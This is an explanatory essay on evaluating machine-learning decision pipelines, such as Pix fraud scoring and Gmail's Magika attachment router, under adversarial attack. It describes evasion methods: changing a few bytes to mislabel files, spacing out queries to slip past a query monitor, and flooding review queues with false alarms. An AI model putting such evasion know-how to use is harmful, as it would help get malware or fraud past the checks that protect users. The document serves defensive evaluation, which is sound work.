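# System-level evaluation of machine-learning decision pipelines under attack

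## What system-level evaluation measures

Many organisations use a machine-learning model as one step in making a decision. A bank scores a payment for fraud before releasing it, and a retailer forecasts demand before ordering stock. System-level evaluation under attack measures what happens to the decisions, and to the people and money that depend on them, when someone deliberately makes the model err. Most research on attacks against machine learning counts only the model's wrong predictions.

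The model is one component of such a system, meaning a part with its own inputs and outputs. The decision pipeline is the chain of models, fixed rules, optimisers and people that turns raw input into action. The outcome is what the action causes in the world, such as lost money or a collision.

### A payment from input to outcome

Pix, the instant-payment network of Brazil's central bank, is a convenient example because its rules are public. It carried about 5.94 billion transactions a month in 2025. Payments settle in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator of the network. A payment moves through the network as follows.

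When a customer orders a transfer, the customer's bank looks up the receiving account's age, its recent activity and any fraud markers that other banks have registered. A model uses this data and the sender's history to compute a score, which is higher for more suspicious payments. A rule then turns the score into a decision, in the simplest case by comparing it with fixed thresholds. The rule lets a payment with a low score settle at once and blocks one with a high score. If the score is in between, the rule raises an alert and holds the payment for a human analyst for at most 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has reached the payment by then, it settles by default. Passing a case to a person or a more expensive model in this way is called escalation.

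After settlement, the victim can still report the fraud, and the receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the account, which is often very little. In 2025 the recovery scheme returned 9% of the value of the fraud claims it accepted. In one case from the central bank's training material, R$863,000 from five victims moved through four hops in under five hours.

| Point in the pipeline | What an evaluator can measure there |
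|---|---|
| Input | What the attacker changed, and what the change cost |
| Score | How well the scores separate fraud from honest payments |
| Decision | How many frauds and honest payments the rule passes, holds or blocks |
| Review | Waiting time, and the share of alerts that expire unread |
| Outcome | Money lost after recovery, honest customers refused, analyst hours spent |

One can also compare the decision taken with the best decision under the true conditions; the extra cost is the decision regret.

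These measurements do not convert into one another by any fixed rate. A common measure of a score is its AUC, the chance that a randomly picked fraud scores higher than a randomly picked honest payment. A scorer with an AUC of 0.82 cut the value lost in PixSim by about a quarter, compared with no intervention. Nobody could have read "a quarter" off "0.82": it also depends on the thresholds, the analysts and the speed at which thieves move the money on. (Zeimarani and colleagues themselves call their absolute loss levels optimistic, since no public figure shows how much real scoring prevents.)

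Staffing alone can far outweigh the model's contribution. In PixSim, 52% of alerts under a fixed rule expired unread. Matching analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of arrivals cut that to 2% without adding hours. Suppose an attacker disguises 100 fraudulent payments so that their scores drop from the blocking range into the alert range. Measured at the model, all 100 attempts succeed. If the same expiry rates held for these payments, and analysts refused every fraud they reached, 52 of the frauds would settle under the first staffing plan and 2 under the second.

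### Attacks and how researchers score them

An evasion attack changes a trained model's inputs to cause errors, while a poisoning attack changes the data from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, also sorts attacks by aim. In an integrity violation, the attacker manipulates the model's predictions to serve their own goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker prevents other users from getting timely and reliable service.

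For payments, evasion looks like a greater worry than poisoning. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue that fraudsters rarely have access to the training data, and that even many of them working in parallel could hardly inject enough transactions to affect a model trained on such large volumes. They ran no experiment to test this. They also point out that evasion is harder with transactions than with images. A transaction cannot have a negative amount, and fraud models usually use features that combine many past transactions, so an attacker has to shape a transaction history rather than change some pixels.

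Accuracy under attack, often called robust accuracy, is the share of cases a model still gets right when an attacker has altered its inputs. For *n* cases with true labels *y*, altered inputs *x′* and a model *f*, it is the number of cases with *f*(*x′*) = *y*, divided by *n*. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate both depend on the limits placed on the attacker as well as on the model. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.07% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 2.25% under projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the model's internals to work out which way to change each pixel, and to 42.67% under Square Attack, which uses only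 the model's outputs. A second version, trained on attacked images, scored 82.60% on clean images, 51.59% under the first attack and 81.32% under the second. When they let either attack run until it succeeded, it succeeded in all 100 trials against both versions. The second version's 51.59% accuracy and the 100% success rate against it come from the same kind of attack, and they differ because of when the attacker had to stop.

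The attacker's goal matters at least as much as the stopping rule. An attacker of Pix could reasonably aim to get the score below the blocking threshold, or to move money out without it being returned. The arithmetic above shows how much the success rates for these two goals can differ.

### How model error and outcome come apart

Later steps may keep an error from causing harm, as when an analyst refuses a disguised payment in time. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that physical objects built to fool a vision model did so in only some video frames, which gives a system that compares frames a chance to detect the attack. Eykholt and colleagues measured a related effect by placing a monitor in front of their classifier. The monitor stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one closely resembled an old one, so an attacker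 had to fool the classifier without triggering the alarm. Against the version trained on attacked images, projected gradient descent succeeded in 7 of 100 trials, down from all of them without the monitor, although the classifier itself was just as vulnerable as before.

How well a system withstands an attack depends on the attacker, though. An adaptive attacker knows the system and its defences and adjusts to them. When Eykholt and colleagues let the attacker put 35 rounds of harmless queries between attacking rounds, successes rose from 7 to 25, and they report that with longer gaps the attacker succeeded in nearly every trial.

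Later steps may also amplify the error. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data outside the range they could handle, and an adversarial input could then compromise the whole system. Making each model more accurate did not fix this. In payments, the review queue is the most obvious step that could amplify errors. Lunghi and colleagues note that an attacker can use false positives to deny service. On a network with Pix's rules, a flood of false alarms would occupy the analysts while other alerts expired and the payments settled, so some losses would come from frauds that the model had flagged correctly.

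An attack that ruins a detector's accuracy can even save its operator money. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) covers fraud detection for software agents that spend money, in a setting where the median payment is $0.007. At an assumed $1.00 per human review, running the detector over the test traffic costs $138, of which $123 is review, to protect $18 of payments. An evasion attack that stopped the detector from flagging anything would therefore reduce the operator's costs, at least until more fraudsters learned of it. Above roughly $0.50 a payment, missed fraud accounts for most of the cost, and such an attack would lose the operator money.

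Finally, the error may change something the system keeps, such as a queue, a stock, a balance or a training set. These cases are awkward because repairing the model does not repair what the system has stored. If an operator restores the fraud model one minute after an attack, the transfers remain settled and any backlog from the attack remains in the review queue. The frauds that passed have also entered the accounts' histories, which the model uses to compute later features. If the bank then labels unreported payments as honest and retrains on them, the error reaches the next model too. Evtimov and colleagues encountered a less obvious example in systems that stored a model's outputs. These systems could not switch to a new model until it had processed enough data, so engineers kept the old version running beside it, and known weaknesses stayed exploitable for long periods.

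*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tests robot policies disturbed by an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the policy's vision. These policies issue movements in short chunks. On a set of long tasks, a policy trained on attacked images recovered in 48.7% of episodes when it took over one chunk into the disturbance, and in 21.8% when it took over after five. On another set of tasks, the figures were 85.7% and 45.2%. Each set had fewer than 30 eligible episodes. The patch stayed in view in both conditions, but the robot had acted on bad information for longer when the takeover came later. The most likely reason for the drop is that the arm and the objects had by then moved into positions that were harder to recover from, though having less time left in the episode may account for part of it. Because of cases like these, evaluators need to measure recovery time separately for the model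 and for the outcome.

### Replay tests and closed-loop tests

Whether a test can measure an attack's effects depends on its design. A replay test runs the system on recorded inputs, so the system's actions do not change its later inputs, as they do in a closed-loop test. Both kinds need a control run of the same system on the same cases without the attack. Otherwise, ordinary fraud and backlog would be counted as damage from the attack.

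Replaying last month's payments takes little effort and shows how many decisions an attack changes. It does not show a thief trying again after a refusal, or an account history that looks more normal with each fraud that passes. The log also doesn't record whether a blocked payment would have been fraud, so it has the least information about the kinds of payments the old rule blocked most often. PixSim avoids this problem by recording whether each simulated payment is fraudulent, regardless of what the policy does with it.

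A closed-loop result is only as reliable as the simulator that produces it. PixSim reproduced Brazil's 2025 recovery rate to within 0.006, but Zeimarani and colleagues report that it did not reproduce the rate for February to April 2026, when banks were moving to new recovery rules at their own pace. An evaluator who relied on the simulator for those months would have miscalculated the recovery part of the loss, with or without an attack.

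### How the system view arose

Computer security has long studied whole systems built from parts that nobody fully trusts. Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, applied this approach to machine learning after examining deployed systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They borrowed two concepts from security, threat modelling, which identifies who would attack, by what means and for what gain, and the work factor, which is the effort a system requires of its attacker. Even attackers who knew every software component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the researchers concluded that a system should stop answering after several "wrong" inputs.

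The paper criticizes accuracy under attack as a measure for two reasons. Benchmarks fix the attacker's abilities in advance, while real attackers adapt. They also mostly allow only small changes to the input, while a real attacker might project a fake road sign onto the street. Both points seem right. The paper draws on access that few outsiders get, but its evidence is harder to judge because it doesn't name the product or say how many flaws were found, so readers can't tell how common they were.

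Some practitioners already thought of their machine-learning projects as pipelines. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their projects. Eleven presented the project as a sequence of steps, six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five drew the model inside its surrounding infrastructure. One participant had seen criminals commit semi-automated fraud by "using gaps in the AI or the processes", which suggests that attackers exploit weaknesses both in the model and in the system around it.

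The researchers interviewed fifteen people at firms with fewer than 200 employees, a sample that cannot represent a whole industry. Two multinationals they approached declined to take part. The interviews also suggest that a broad view of a system is not enough to identify threats. Some participants who described their systems at a high level had trouble naming a specific threat, and one said the threats were "everywhere".

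Eykholt and colleagues then considered what happens before and after the model errs. They argued that published attacks tend to start with the attacker already inside the system. In their example, the attack targets a model that flags improper access to hospital records. An attacker who could see every access log got all of his covering requests past the detector, while one with partial knowledge got 25% of them past. Even partial knowledge meant seeing about 24,700 of a week's access records, and they estimated that a doctor would see about 140. Gathering such information takes time and leaves traces, which gives the defender a chance to step in before any prediction goes wrong. They also asked for more work on recovery after an attack, which they thought the field had almost entirely neglected.

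They raise a fair objection to relying on this. An attacker can send only harmless queries, train a copy of the model on the answers and prepare the attack offline, where no monitor will see it. The model's own weakness then matters again. This case is also not wholly independent of the earlier one, since Eykholt and Evtimov had written together in 2018 about stickers that fool road-sign classifiers.

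By 2025, official guidance included part of this argument. Vassilev and colleagues write that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. But they leave attacks on the platform itself out of their taxonomy, as a matter for traditional cybersecurity.

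## Drawing the system boundary and stating the attack

Before choosing an attack, the evaluator should list every step between the input an attacker can reach and the outcome, because a test cannot find damage in steps it leaves out. Gmail's scanning of email attachments is a good example because Google has published parts of how it works, and a team from Google and Google DeepMind has attacked it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) targeted Magika, a model in that service that identifies an attachment's file type.

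### Listing the steps

The attacker controls a file and the message that carries it. Gmail applies fixed rules as soon as someone attaches the file. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists more than 50 extensions that users cannot attach, including .exe and .js, even inside an archive. A fast scan then looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Gmail identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. It chooses the scanner using the Magika model, older file-type tools and rules based on the extension. Gmail routes files this way because running every specialised scanner on every file would cost too much. *Magika* (2024), which introduced the model, puts the volume at hundreds of billions of files a week.

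Google's *Set up rules to detect harmful attachments* describes an additional step, Security Sandbox, which scans attachments in a virtual environment and sends messages with suspicious ones to the spam folder. Only certain business editions include it, and it is off by default. Finally, a person opens the attachment or ignores it, and malware does harm only if it runs on someone's device.

The evaluator then goes through the list again and marks stored states, retraining loops, people and fallback rules.

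The stored states include the mailbox, where delivered mail stays, and information about attachments that the sandbox flagged. Google saves this information for use in its other products, so a wrong verdict might have effects outside Gmail.

The retraining loop is easy to miss because it runs slowly. Magika's developers can collect training files from GitHub and from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and both accept uploads from the public. In principle, a poisoning attack could start there, but Nasr and colleagues did not test one.

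The people in the decision pipeline include administrators as well as recipients. Google's *Filter messages with attachments* describes how administrators can quarantine messages and review them before release. Gmail also shows warnings to recipients by default, according to Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection*, so their responses are part of the pipeline.

Fallback rules cover cases that a component cannot handle. When Magika's confidence is low, it returns a generic type such as "unknown", so the evaluator needs to find out which scanner receives those files. Size limits can have a similar effect. Gmail's content filters, which administrators set up separately from malware scanning, do not scan files larger than 10 MB.

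The list should also give the version of each component, so that readers can tell which model a success rate applies to. The version of Magika that Nasr and colleagues attacked recognised 113 file types, while the public release described in Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) recognises more than 200. Gmail's copy has differed from the public one since the study.

### What each boundary hides

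A step belongs inside the test if it can change whether a model error leads to the outcome. If a step is too expensive or too secret to run, the evaluator can replace it with a stand-in, or leave it out and write down what the test assumes about it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) recommends quantifying and justifying such assumptions even when a component is completely closed to outsiders. "The PDF scanner catches 95% of these files when it receives them" is more useful than "The scanner is out of scope" because someone with access can later check the figure.

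Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. A test that starts at the model's input and lets the attacker set any of those bytes will count some broken, harmless files as successful attacks. It can also underestimate the attacker, who can rearrange the whole file to influence which bytes the model receives. Attacks optimised through preprocessing, discussed later under clean, attacked and defended runs, therefore have to start from the raw file.

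If the test stops at the router, every misrouted file counts as a successful attack, even one that a later step would have caught. The test also leaves out Gmail's bans on certain file types, which Magika helps enforce. An executable labelled as something else could get around such a ban even if it fooled no malware scanner.

A test that stops at the delivery decision does not measure the loss, which may come days later or never. One attachment opened on an accountant's computer can do more harm than a thousand that nobody opens. The test also leaves out any loss the provider prevents by withdrawing mail after delivery.

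A test that contains only malicious mail can't measure how a defence affects legitimate mail. Security Sandbox can delay a message by up to three minutes. A defence that sent more attachments there might stop more malware, but it would also delay legitimate mail, and the attack success rate would reflect only the improvement.

### Stating the attack

Once the boundary is drawn, the evaluator can state the attacker's goal as an outcome, such as "run malware on a recipient's computer", rather than "make Magika mislabel a PDF". If the evaluator can observe only delivery, the stated goal should be delivery, and the results don't support claims about infected computers.

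The statement must also specify the attacker's access and knowledge. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) usefully treats these separately. Its eleven kinds of access range from control of the whole pipeline to tampering with what a sensor records. It distinguishes an attacker who can query a model and see its scores from one who sees only its decisions. Someone with two Gmail accounts sees less than either, only whether a message arrived. That person could still have complete knowledge of the model, because at the time of the study Gmail used the same parameters as the public Magika, which anyone could download.

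The budget should limit something that constrains the attacker. The usual limit on changes to an image is based on the assumption that a person would notice a large change. Nasr and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for malware, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous if it still runs. They still count bytes as a rough measure of difficulty and to compare defences. If the attack is stated in terms of outcomes, I expect limits on messages, accounts and computing power to matter more.

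Duration covers both how long the attacker may act and how long the evaluator keeps watching afterwards. For email, the evaluator has to keep watching long enough for people to open their messages.

### The attack on Gmail's router

Nasr and colleagues first attacked Magika by itself, using ten files of each of the 113 types. They ignored whether the altered files still worked. Changing five bytes was enough to make the model mislabel 90% of the files, and changing fewer than three was enough for over half of them.

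They then took seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and changed only parts of each file that did not affect its function. With this restriction they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% in every format, and with no limit on bytes they always succeeded. So a boundary at the model's input made the attack look easier than it was, but not by enough to change the conclusion, since 13 bytes is still less than 1% of that input.

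| Model | What the attacker has | Files | Bytes changed | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The exact model | All 113 types, working or not | 5 | 90% |
| Original | The exact model | Seven formats, still valid | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a different random start | One similar model | All 113 types | 10 | 35% |
| With the new defence | 512 similar models | All 113 types | 50 | 20% |

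All of these rates describe the router. They also weight each file type equally, so a rare format counts as much as PDF, but malware senders have no reason to use file types in equal proportions.

The researchers tested the attack on the whole service with only one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners did not recognise it, so the signature scan would not stop it. Gmail appeared to send any file with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the attack could only work on a file without that extension. The file also had to get past the older file-type tools. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account the researchers controlled, and it opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22. On other systems, the missing extension might keep a recipient from opening it.

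This shows that an error in the router could defeat the service, but not how often it would. The paper's abstract moves directly from the 90% figure to sending malware over Gmail, so a reader could easily take 90% as the share of malware that gets through. One delivery cannot support any such rate. The paper also reports no control run with the same PDF, also without its extension but with its bytes unchanged. Nasr and colleagues state that the service would have detected the unaltered file. That may well be true, but it would have been worth showing, because they had deliberately picked a file that other scanners missed.

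The researchers then looked for a defence that would be practical for Gmail. Keeping a retrained copy of the model private helped only against a weak attacker, because an attacker who trained many similar models could find changes that also fooled the private copy. Training on attacked files made small changes less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10-byte changes, and to below 90% for 15-byte changes. At Gmail's volume, a drop of two percentage points could mean billions more wrong labels a week, although the test used a different mix of files from Gmail's.

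Gmail deployed a different defence. Before the model reads the bytes, the service scrambles them with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can train similar models, but changes that fool those models mostly fail on Gmail's. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and the researchers report little loss of accuracy from a single round.

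The fair comparison is between the first and last rows of the table, which use the same files. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 5 bytes before the change and 20% of the time with 50 bytes after it. The attacker also went from having the exact model to having only imitations of it. The defence works by restricting this access, so the comparison is legitimate, but the improvement depends on the key staying secret. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access, or with a large enough budget for trial and error, could still succeed. They say that none of their attacks still works against the deployed service, but give no success rate for the whole service after the change. Outsiders would struggle to check the numbers because the training data is proprietary and the attack code is not public.

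### What attack graphs add

Few organisations can test every route into a system this thoroughly. Finding and ranking the routes with an attack graph takes less work. An attack graph is a diagram of the conditions an attacker must meet to reach a goal. Security teams already use these graphs for computer networks, and Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that generates them, to machine-learning systems.

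They first listed 15 parts of a typical production system, from raw data storage through labelling and training to monitoring the finished model. Facts about these parts and about the attacker become nodes in the graph. One fact might be that the model retrains continuously, another that the attacker can write to the training data. Rules derive new facts from existing ones. A rule for poisoning, for example, requires both of those facts and several more, such as the ability to query the model afterwards.

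The program then estimates how likely the attacker is to reach each node. All the conditions of a rule must hold, so it multiplies their likelihoods. If either of two rules would establish a fact, with likelihoods *p* and *q*, the fact gets *p* + *q* − *pq*. The risk at node *a* is its impact *I* times this likelihood *LH*:

Risk(*a*) = *I*(*a*) × *LH*(*a*)

Bitton and colleagues give the example of a company whose prediction service is open to the internet. In an evasion attack, an attacker could query the service until some altered input fooled the model. This has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.2. Another attacker could break into the company's web server (likelihood 0.71), use it to reach the database of training data (0.61) and poison the model (0.35). The impact is higher, at 0.66, but multiplying the three likelihoods by the impact gives a risk of only 0.1.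 Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with the evasion attack first.

The graph is useful for drawing the boundary on the attacker's side, because someone testing the model alone would probably never have thought of the web server. I trust the ranking of routes much less. The likelihoods come from a three-value scale that the paper uses inconsistently. Its formula assigns 0.71 to an attack with low performance, but its example uses 0.35. The example makes more sense, so the formula is probably a slip. With 0.71, though, both routes come out at about 0.20, and there is no longer a reason to fix one before the other. Multiplying the likelihoods also treats the steps as independent, although an attacker who can break into the web server is probably better than average at breaking into the database.

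The graph leaves most outcomes of an attack unmeasured. None of its 15 parts is a rule that acts on the prediction or a person who reviews it, and the attacker's goal in the example is only to evade the model. The impact values represent types of security violation, in a scoring system based on the judgement of eight experts. The experts agreed fairly well, but nobody ran a system and measured a loss. The score would also be the same whether a poisoned model lasted an hour or a month, even though the company in the example retrains its model every hour.

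Later methods still rely on scores. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) ask the system's owner to complete a questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time. The owner rates how bad each kind of violation would be, and the program looks up success rates from published attacks on comparable models. They tried it on six systems, including one for email security, and found that the results agreed well with expert analysis. This could help an evaluator choose which attacks to test. But a published rate measures success at the original study's goal, so the 90% from the Gmail study would enter the calculation as a success rate against the router. *ATAG* (2025) applies attack graphs to software agents, and it too multiplies scores to calculate the risk of a path.

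### A boundary and threat statement for the malware case

The statement below is for a mail provider testing a service like Gmail's, with its own permission and on isolated test devices. The budget and duration are placeholders.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Attachment scanning, with the version and settings of every component |
| Attacker's input | The raw file, its name and the message carrying it |
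| Main outcome | Malware runs on a recipient's test device |
| Side effects | Honest attachments blocked, and minutes of delay to honest mail |
| Steps inside the test | Extension rules, signature scan, all file-type routers, specialised scanners, sandbox (one run with it on, one with it off), delivery, opening the file on each common operating system |
| Steps outside the test | The recipient's choice to open the file: assume that everyone tries, and report this as an upper limit. Financial loss after infection: make no claim |
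| Stored states | Mailboxes, signature lists and saved attachment records: restore them before each run and compare them afterwards |
| Retraining | Frozen during the test, so the results do not cover poisoning |
| People | Administrators review quarantined mail under their normal instructions |
| Fallback rules | Record what happens to files of unknown type, oversized files and files whose scan times out |
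| Attacker's goal | Run the malware on at least one test device |
| Access | Ordinary mail accounts; the attacker sees only whether messages reach their own accounts |
| Knowledge | The public model, similar training data and the design of the defence, but not its key. Repeat the test with an attacker who has the key |
| Budget | 1,000 messages, 20 accounts and enough computing power to train 512 similar models; any number of changed bytes, provided the malware still works |
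| Duration | Seven days of attack, then 30 days of observation |
| Control run | The same malware, file names, messages and settings, without the changes aimed at the model |
| Success rates | Report separately the shares of malicious files sent that the service misroutes, that it delivers and that run on a device |

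## Choosing the outcome to measure

The mail provider in the last example would finish its test knowing how many devices were infected and how many minutes late legitimate mail arrived. Suppose a defence prevents three infections and delays every message by ten seconds. The provider cannot tell from the counts alone whether that is a good trade. It also has to put a value on the harm from an infection and from a delay, and to separate the losses caused by the attack from those the system would have had anyway.

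### Judging the decision as well as the prediction

Developers usually test an automated decision system as a predictor, by comparing its scores with known results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging the system as an intervention, meaning a change in how an institution treats people. The paper treats accuracy as partial evidence because it covers only the part of the pipeline up to the score.

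One example is a US programme that required unemployed people to use training and employment services if a model predicted they would spend a long time on benefits. The model predicted time on benefits more accurately than earlier models from other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An attack that scrambled the predictions would have ruined the model's accuracy, but the services might still have helped about as much as before.

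Liu and colleagues use two cases to show when a prediction is enough to guide a decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and its usefulness in either weather is already known. A doctor prescribing a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it, but can observe only one of the two. Blocking a payment resembles the umbrella case, because the bank's decision doesn't affect whether the payment is fraudulent. An evaluator can therefore assign a monetary value to each combination of decision and truth in advance. For decisions like the doctor's, the evaluator needs an experiment or a simulator to estimate the decision's effect.

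### Decision regret

When the evaluator can price decisions in advance, decision regret measures how much a wrong prediction cost. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, who credit the measure to Elmachtoub and Grigas, write it as

DR(*c*, *ĉ*) = *f*(*w*\*(*ĉ*), *c*) − *f*(*w*\*(*c*), *c*)

Here *c* is the true conditions, such as tomorrow's travel time on each road, and *ĉ* is the model's prediction of them. *w* is a decision, such as a route, and *f*(*w*, *c*) is its cost under the true conditions. *w*\*(*ĉ*) is the decision with the lowest cost under the predicted conditions, and *w*\*(*c*) is the one with the lowest cost under the true conditions. The formula therefore subtracts the lowest achievable cost from the actual cost of the decision made.

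Suppose road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 34. If a model predicts 45 minutes for A and 50 for B, it is off by at least 15 minutes on each road, but the driver still picks A and the regret is zero. If a model predicts 33 and 32, it is within three minutes on each, but the driver picks B, for a regret of four minutes.

If two decisions look equally good under the prediction, the optimiser may return either, even though their real costs can differ. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses the highest regret among the tied decisions. An evaluator can do the same, or fix one tie-breaking rule for every run, so that an arbitrary switch between tied decisions is not mistaken for damage from the attack. The paper also reports that making a predictor robust to worst-case changes in its inputs did not by itself make the decisions robust, because that training did not account for which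 errors would change a decision.

An evaluator can roughly estimate how much prediction errors affect decisions before attacking anything. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) describes how to simulate a classifier with chosen rates of correct detections and false alarms, pass its predictions to the optimiser and compute the expected regret. This shows how accurate a model has to be for the decisions to be good enough. The method is less reliable for predicting the effect of an attack, since an attacker will try to cause the errors that benefit them most, and these may increase regret far more than the same number of simulated errors.

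### Damage from an attack

The damage from an attack is the loss in the attacked run minus the loss in the control run. It differs from regret, which also counts losses from bad decisions the system would make without an attack.

A bank processes 10,000 payments. In the control run, its model misses 10 frauds worth $5,000 each and gets everything else right. The attack hides another 20 frauds of the same value. Accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but the money lost rises from $50,000 to $150,000. Perfect decisions would have lost nothing, so the regret under attack is $150,000, and the damage is the $100,000 increase over the control run.

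If the attack had instead made the bank hold 20 legitimate payments, at $5 of analyst time each, accuracy would have fallen by the same 0.2 points and the damage would have been $100.

In this example, the damage equals the regret under attack minus the regret in the control run, because the cost of the best decision is the same in both and cancels out. If the attack changes the true conditions, for instance by filling the review queue so that even perfect decisions would cost more, that cost no longer cancels and the evaluator should subtract total costs instead. When losses continue after the attack ends, the subtraction must also cover that period, as explained in the later section on damage that outlasts recovery.

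In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) measured both the regret under attack and the change in regret. Farhat took the absolute value of the change in each case, so a case in which the attack improved the decision counted as harm. An evaluator who wants to measure damage should keep the sign of the change.

Farhat's experiments also show why damage alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Farhat compared ten methods that train a model to make good decisions with the usual method, which trains it to make accurate predictions. One task was a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with values derived from Irish electricity prices. Farhat altered the inputs slightly to increase either the prediction error or the regret. The models with the lowest regret before the attack held up best when it targeted prediction error. When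 it targeted regret, the order reversed, and the models with the highest initial regret changed least.

Farhat's explanation is that these models had never learned to make good decisions, so the attack had less to spoil. Alternatively, the attack may have been weak against them, since it relied on each training method's own approximation of regret, and a poor approximation would give it poor directions. The reversal did not appear in the other two tasks, choosing a portfolio and finding a route across a map, where the models generally held up under both attacks. Still, a buyer who looked only at the knapsack damage figures could choose a model that made bad decisions even without an attack. It is safer to report the control and attacked results alongside the difference between them.

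### Cost tables and the objection to them

A cost table gives the cost of each combination of decision and truth. For a yes-or-no decision, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set the cost of a correct decision to zero, of a false alarm to *c* and of a miss to 1 − *c*, with *c* between 0 and 1. (This *c* is a price, unlike the *c* in the regret formula.) If π is the share of cases that are truly positive, the average cost is

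*R* = *c* × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − *c*) × π × miss rate

With *c* set to one half, accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*, so it gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers.

For fraud, even assigning one cost to each type of error is too coarse. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that getting a $2,000 payment past a detector can be worth far more to a thief than getting a $200 one through. They model an attacker who attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. In their experiments, defences that gave every case equal importance could make a model less robust against attackers who valued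 some cases more than others. The evaluator should therefore count each missed fraud at the value of the transaction.

Deciding how much weight to give many of these harms requires a value judgement. Financial records don't include the value of sparing an honest customer a refused payment, and an evaluator could choose a figure that makes a favoured system win. Leaving these harms out of the evaluation doesn't avoid the judgement. Flores and colleagues note that in criminal sentencing, a model built for accuracy gives equal weight to wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release, which few legal systems would accept.

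It is better to publish the cost table and show whether the systems rank the same under other plausible tables. For example, a bank that tests two systems under the same attack, with each missed fraud costing $5,000, could check whether the ranking changes at other plausible amounts.

| System | Missed frauds | Honest payments refused | Total at $20 per refusal | Total at $200 per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
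| A | 30 | 100 | $152,000 | $170,000 |
| B | 20 | 400 | $108,000 | $180,000 |

The ranking changes when a refusal costs about $167. If nobody can justify a cost above $50, system B is better and the exact cost doesn't matter. If customers often leave the bank after a refusal, $200 may be realistic, and the bank has to find out how often they leave before it can choose.

Some evaluators average over every possible cost ratio by using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. Critics in medicine objected that this includes ratios no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range, such as values of *c* from 5% to 20%. They assume that the operator treats the scores as probabilities and picks the best threshold for each cost ratio. An operator under attack has misleading scores and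 a threshold already in place, so in an attack test it makes more sense to keep the deployed threshold and vary only the costs. The evaluator should also show the ranking at both ends of the range, since an average can hide a reversal.

Publishing the table does not settle who gets to choose the range, and the people harmed are often not the ones who put a monetary value on the harm. Many people also refuse to convert some outcomes, such as deaths, into money. The evaluator can report those outcomes in their own units beside the total.

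### Summarising losses across many runs

How an evaluator summarises the costs of simulated runs can change which system looks better. Suppose that in 100 simulated weeks of attack, one system loses $100,000 every week, while another loses nothing in 98 weeks and $5 million in each of the other two. Both lose an average of $100,000 a week. The chance of losing more than $1 million in a week is zero for the steady system and 2% for the erratic one. If the threshold is $50,000 instead, the chance is 100% for the steady system and still 2% for the erratic one, which now looks far safer.

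Tail loss is the average loss in the worst cases. Over the worst five weeks, it is $100,000 for the steady system and $2 million for the erratic one. A related measure, value at risk, is the loss that a chosen share of weeks does not exceed. For a 95% share, it is $100,000 for the steady system and zero for the erratic one, because the erratic system's disasters fall in the remaining 5% of weeks. Tail measures also need many runs. If each week has a 2% chance of disaster, a test of 100 independent weeks has about a 13% chance of containing none.

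| Measure | Decision it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Budgeting, when the operator could absorb any single loss | A rare disaster can have the same average as a steady small loss |
| Probability of exceeding a damage limit | Deciding whether to deploy, when a loss above the limit would ruin the operator | The result depends on the limit, and a loss just above it counts the same as one far above it |
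| Tail loss | Setting reserves or buying insurance | It rests on few runs and can stay flat while ordinary losses grow |
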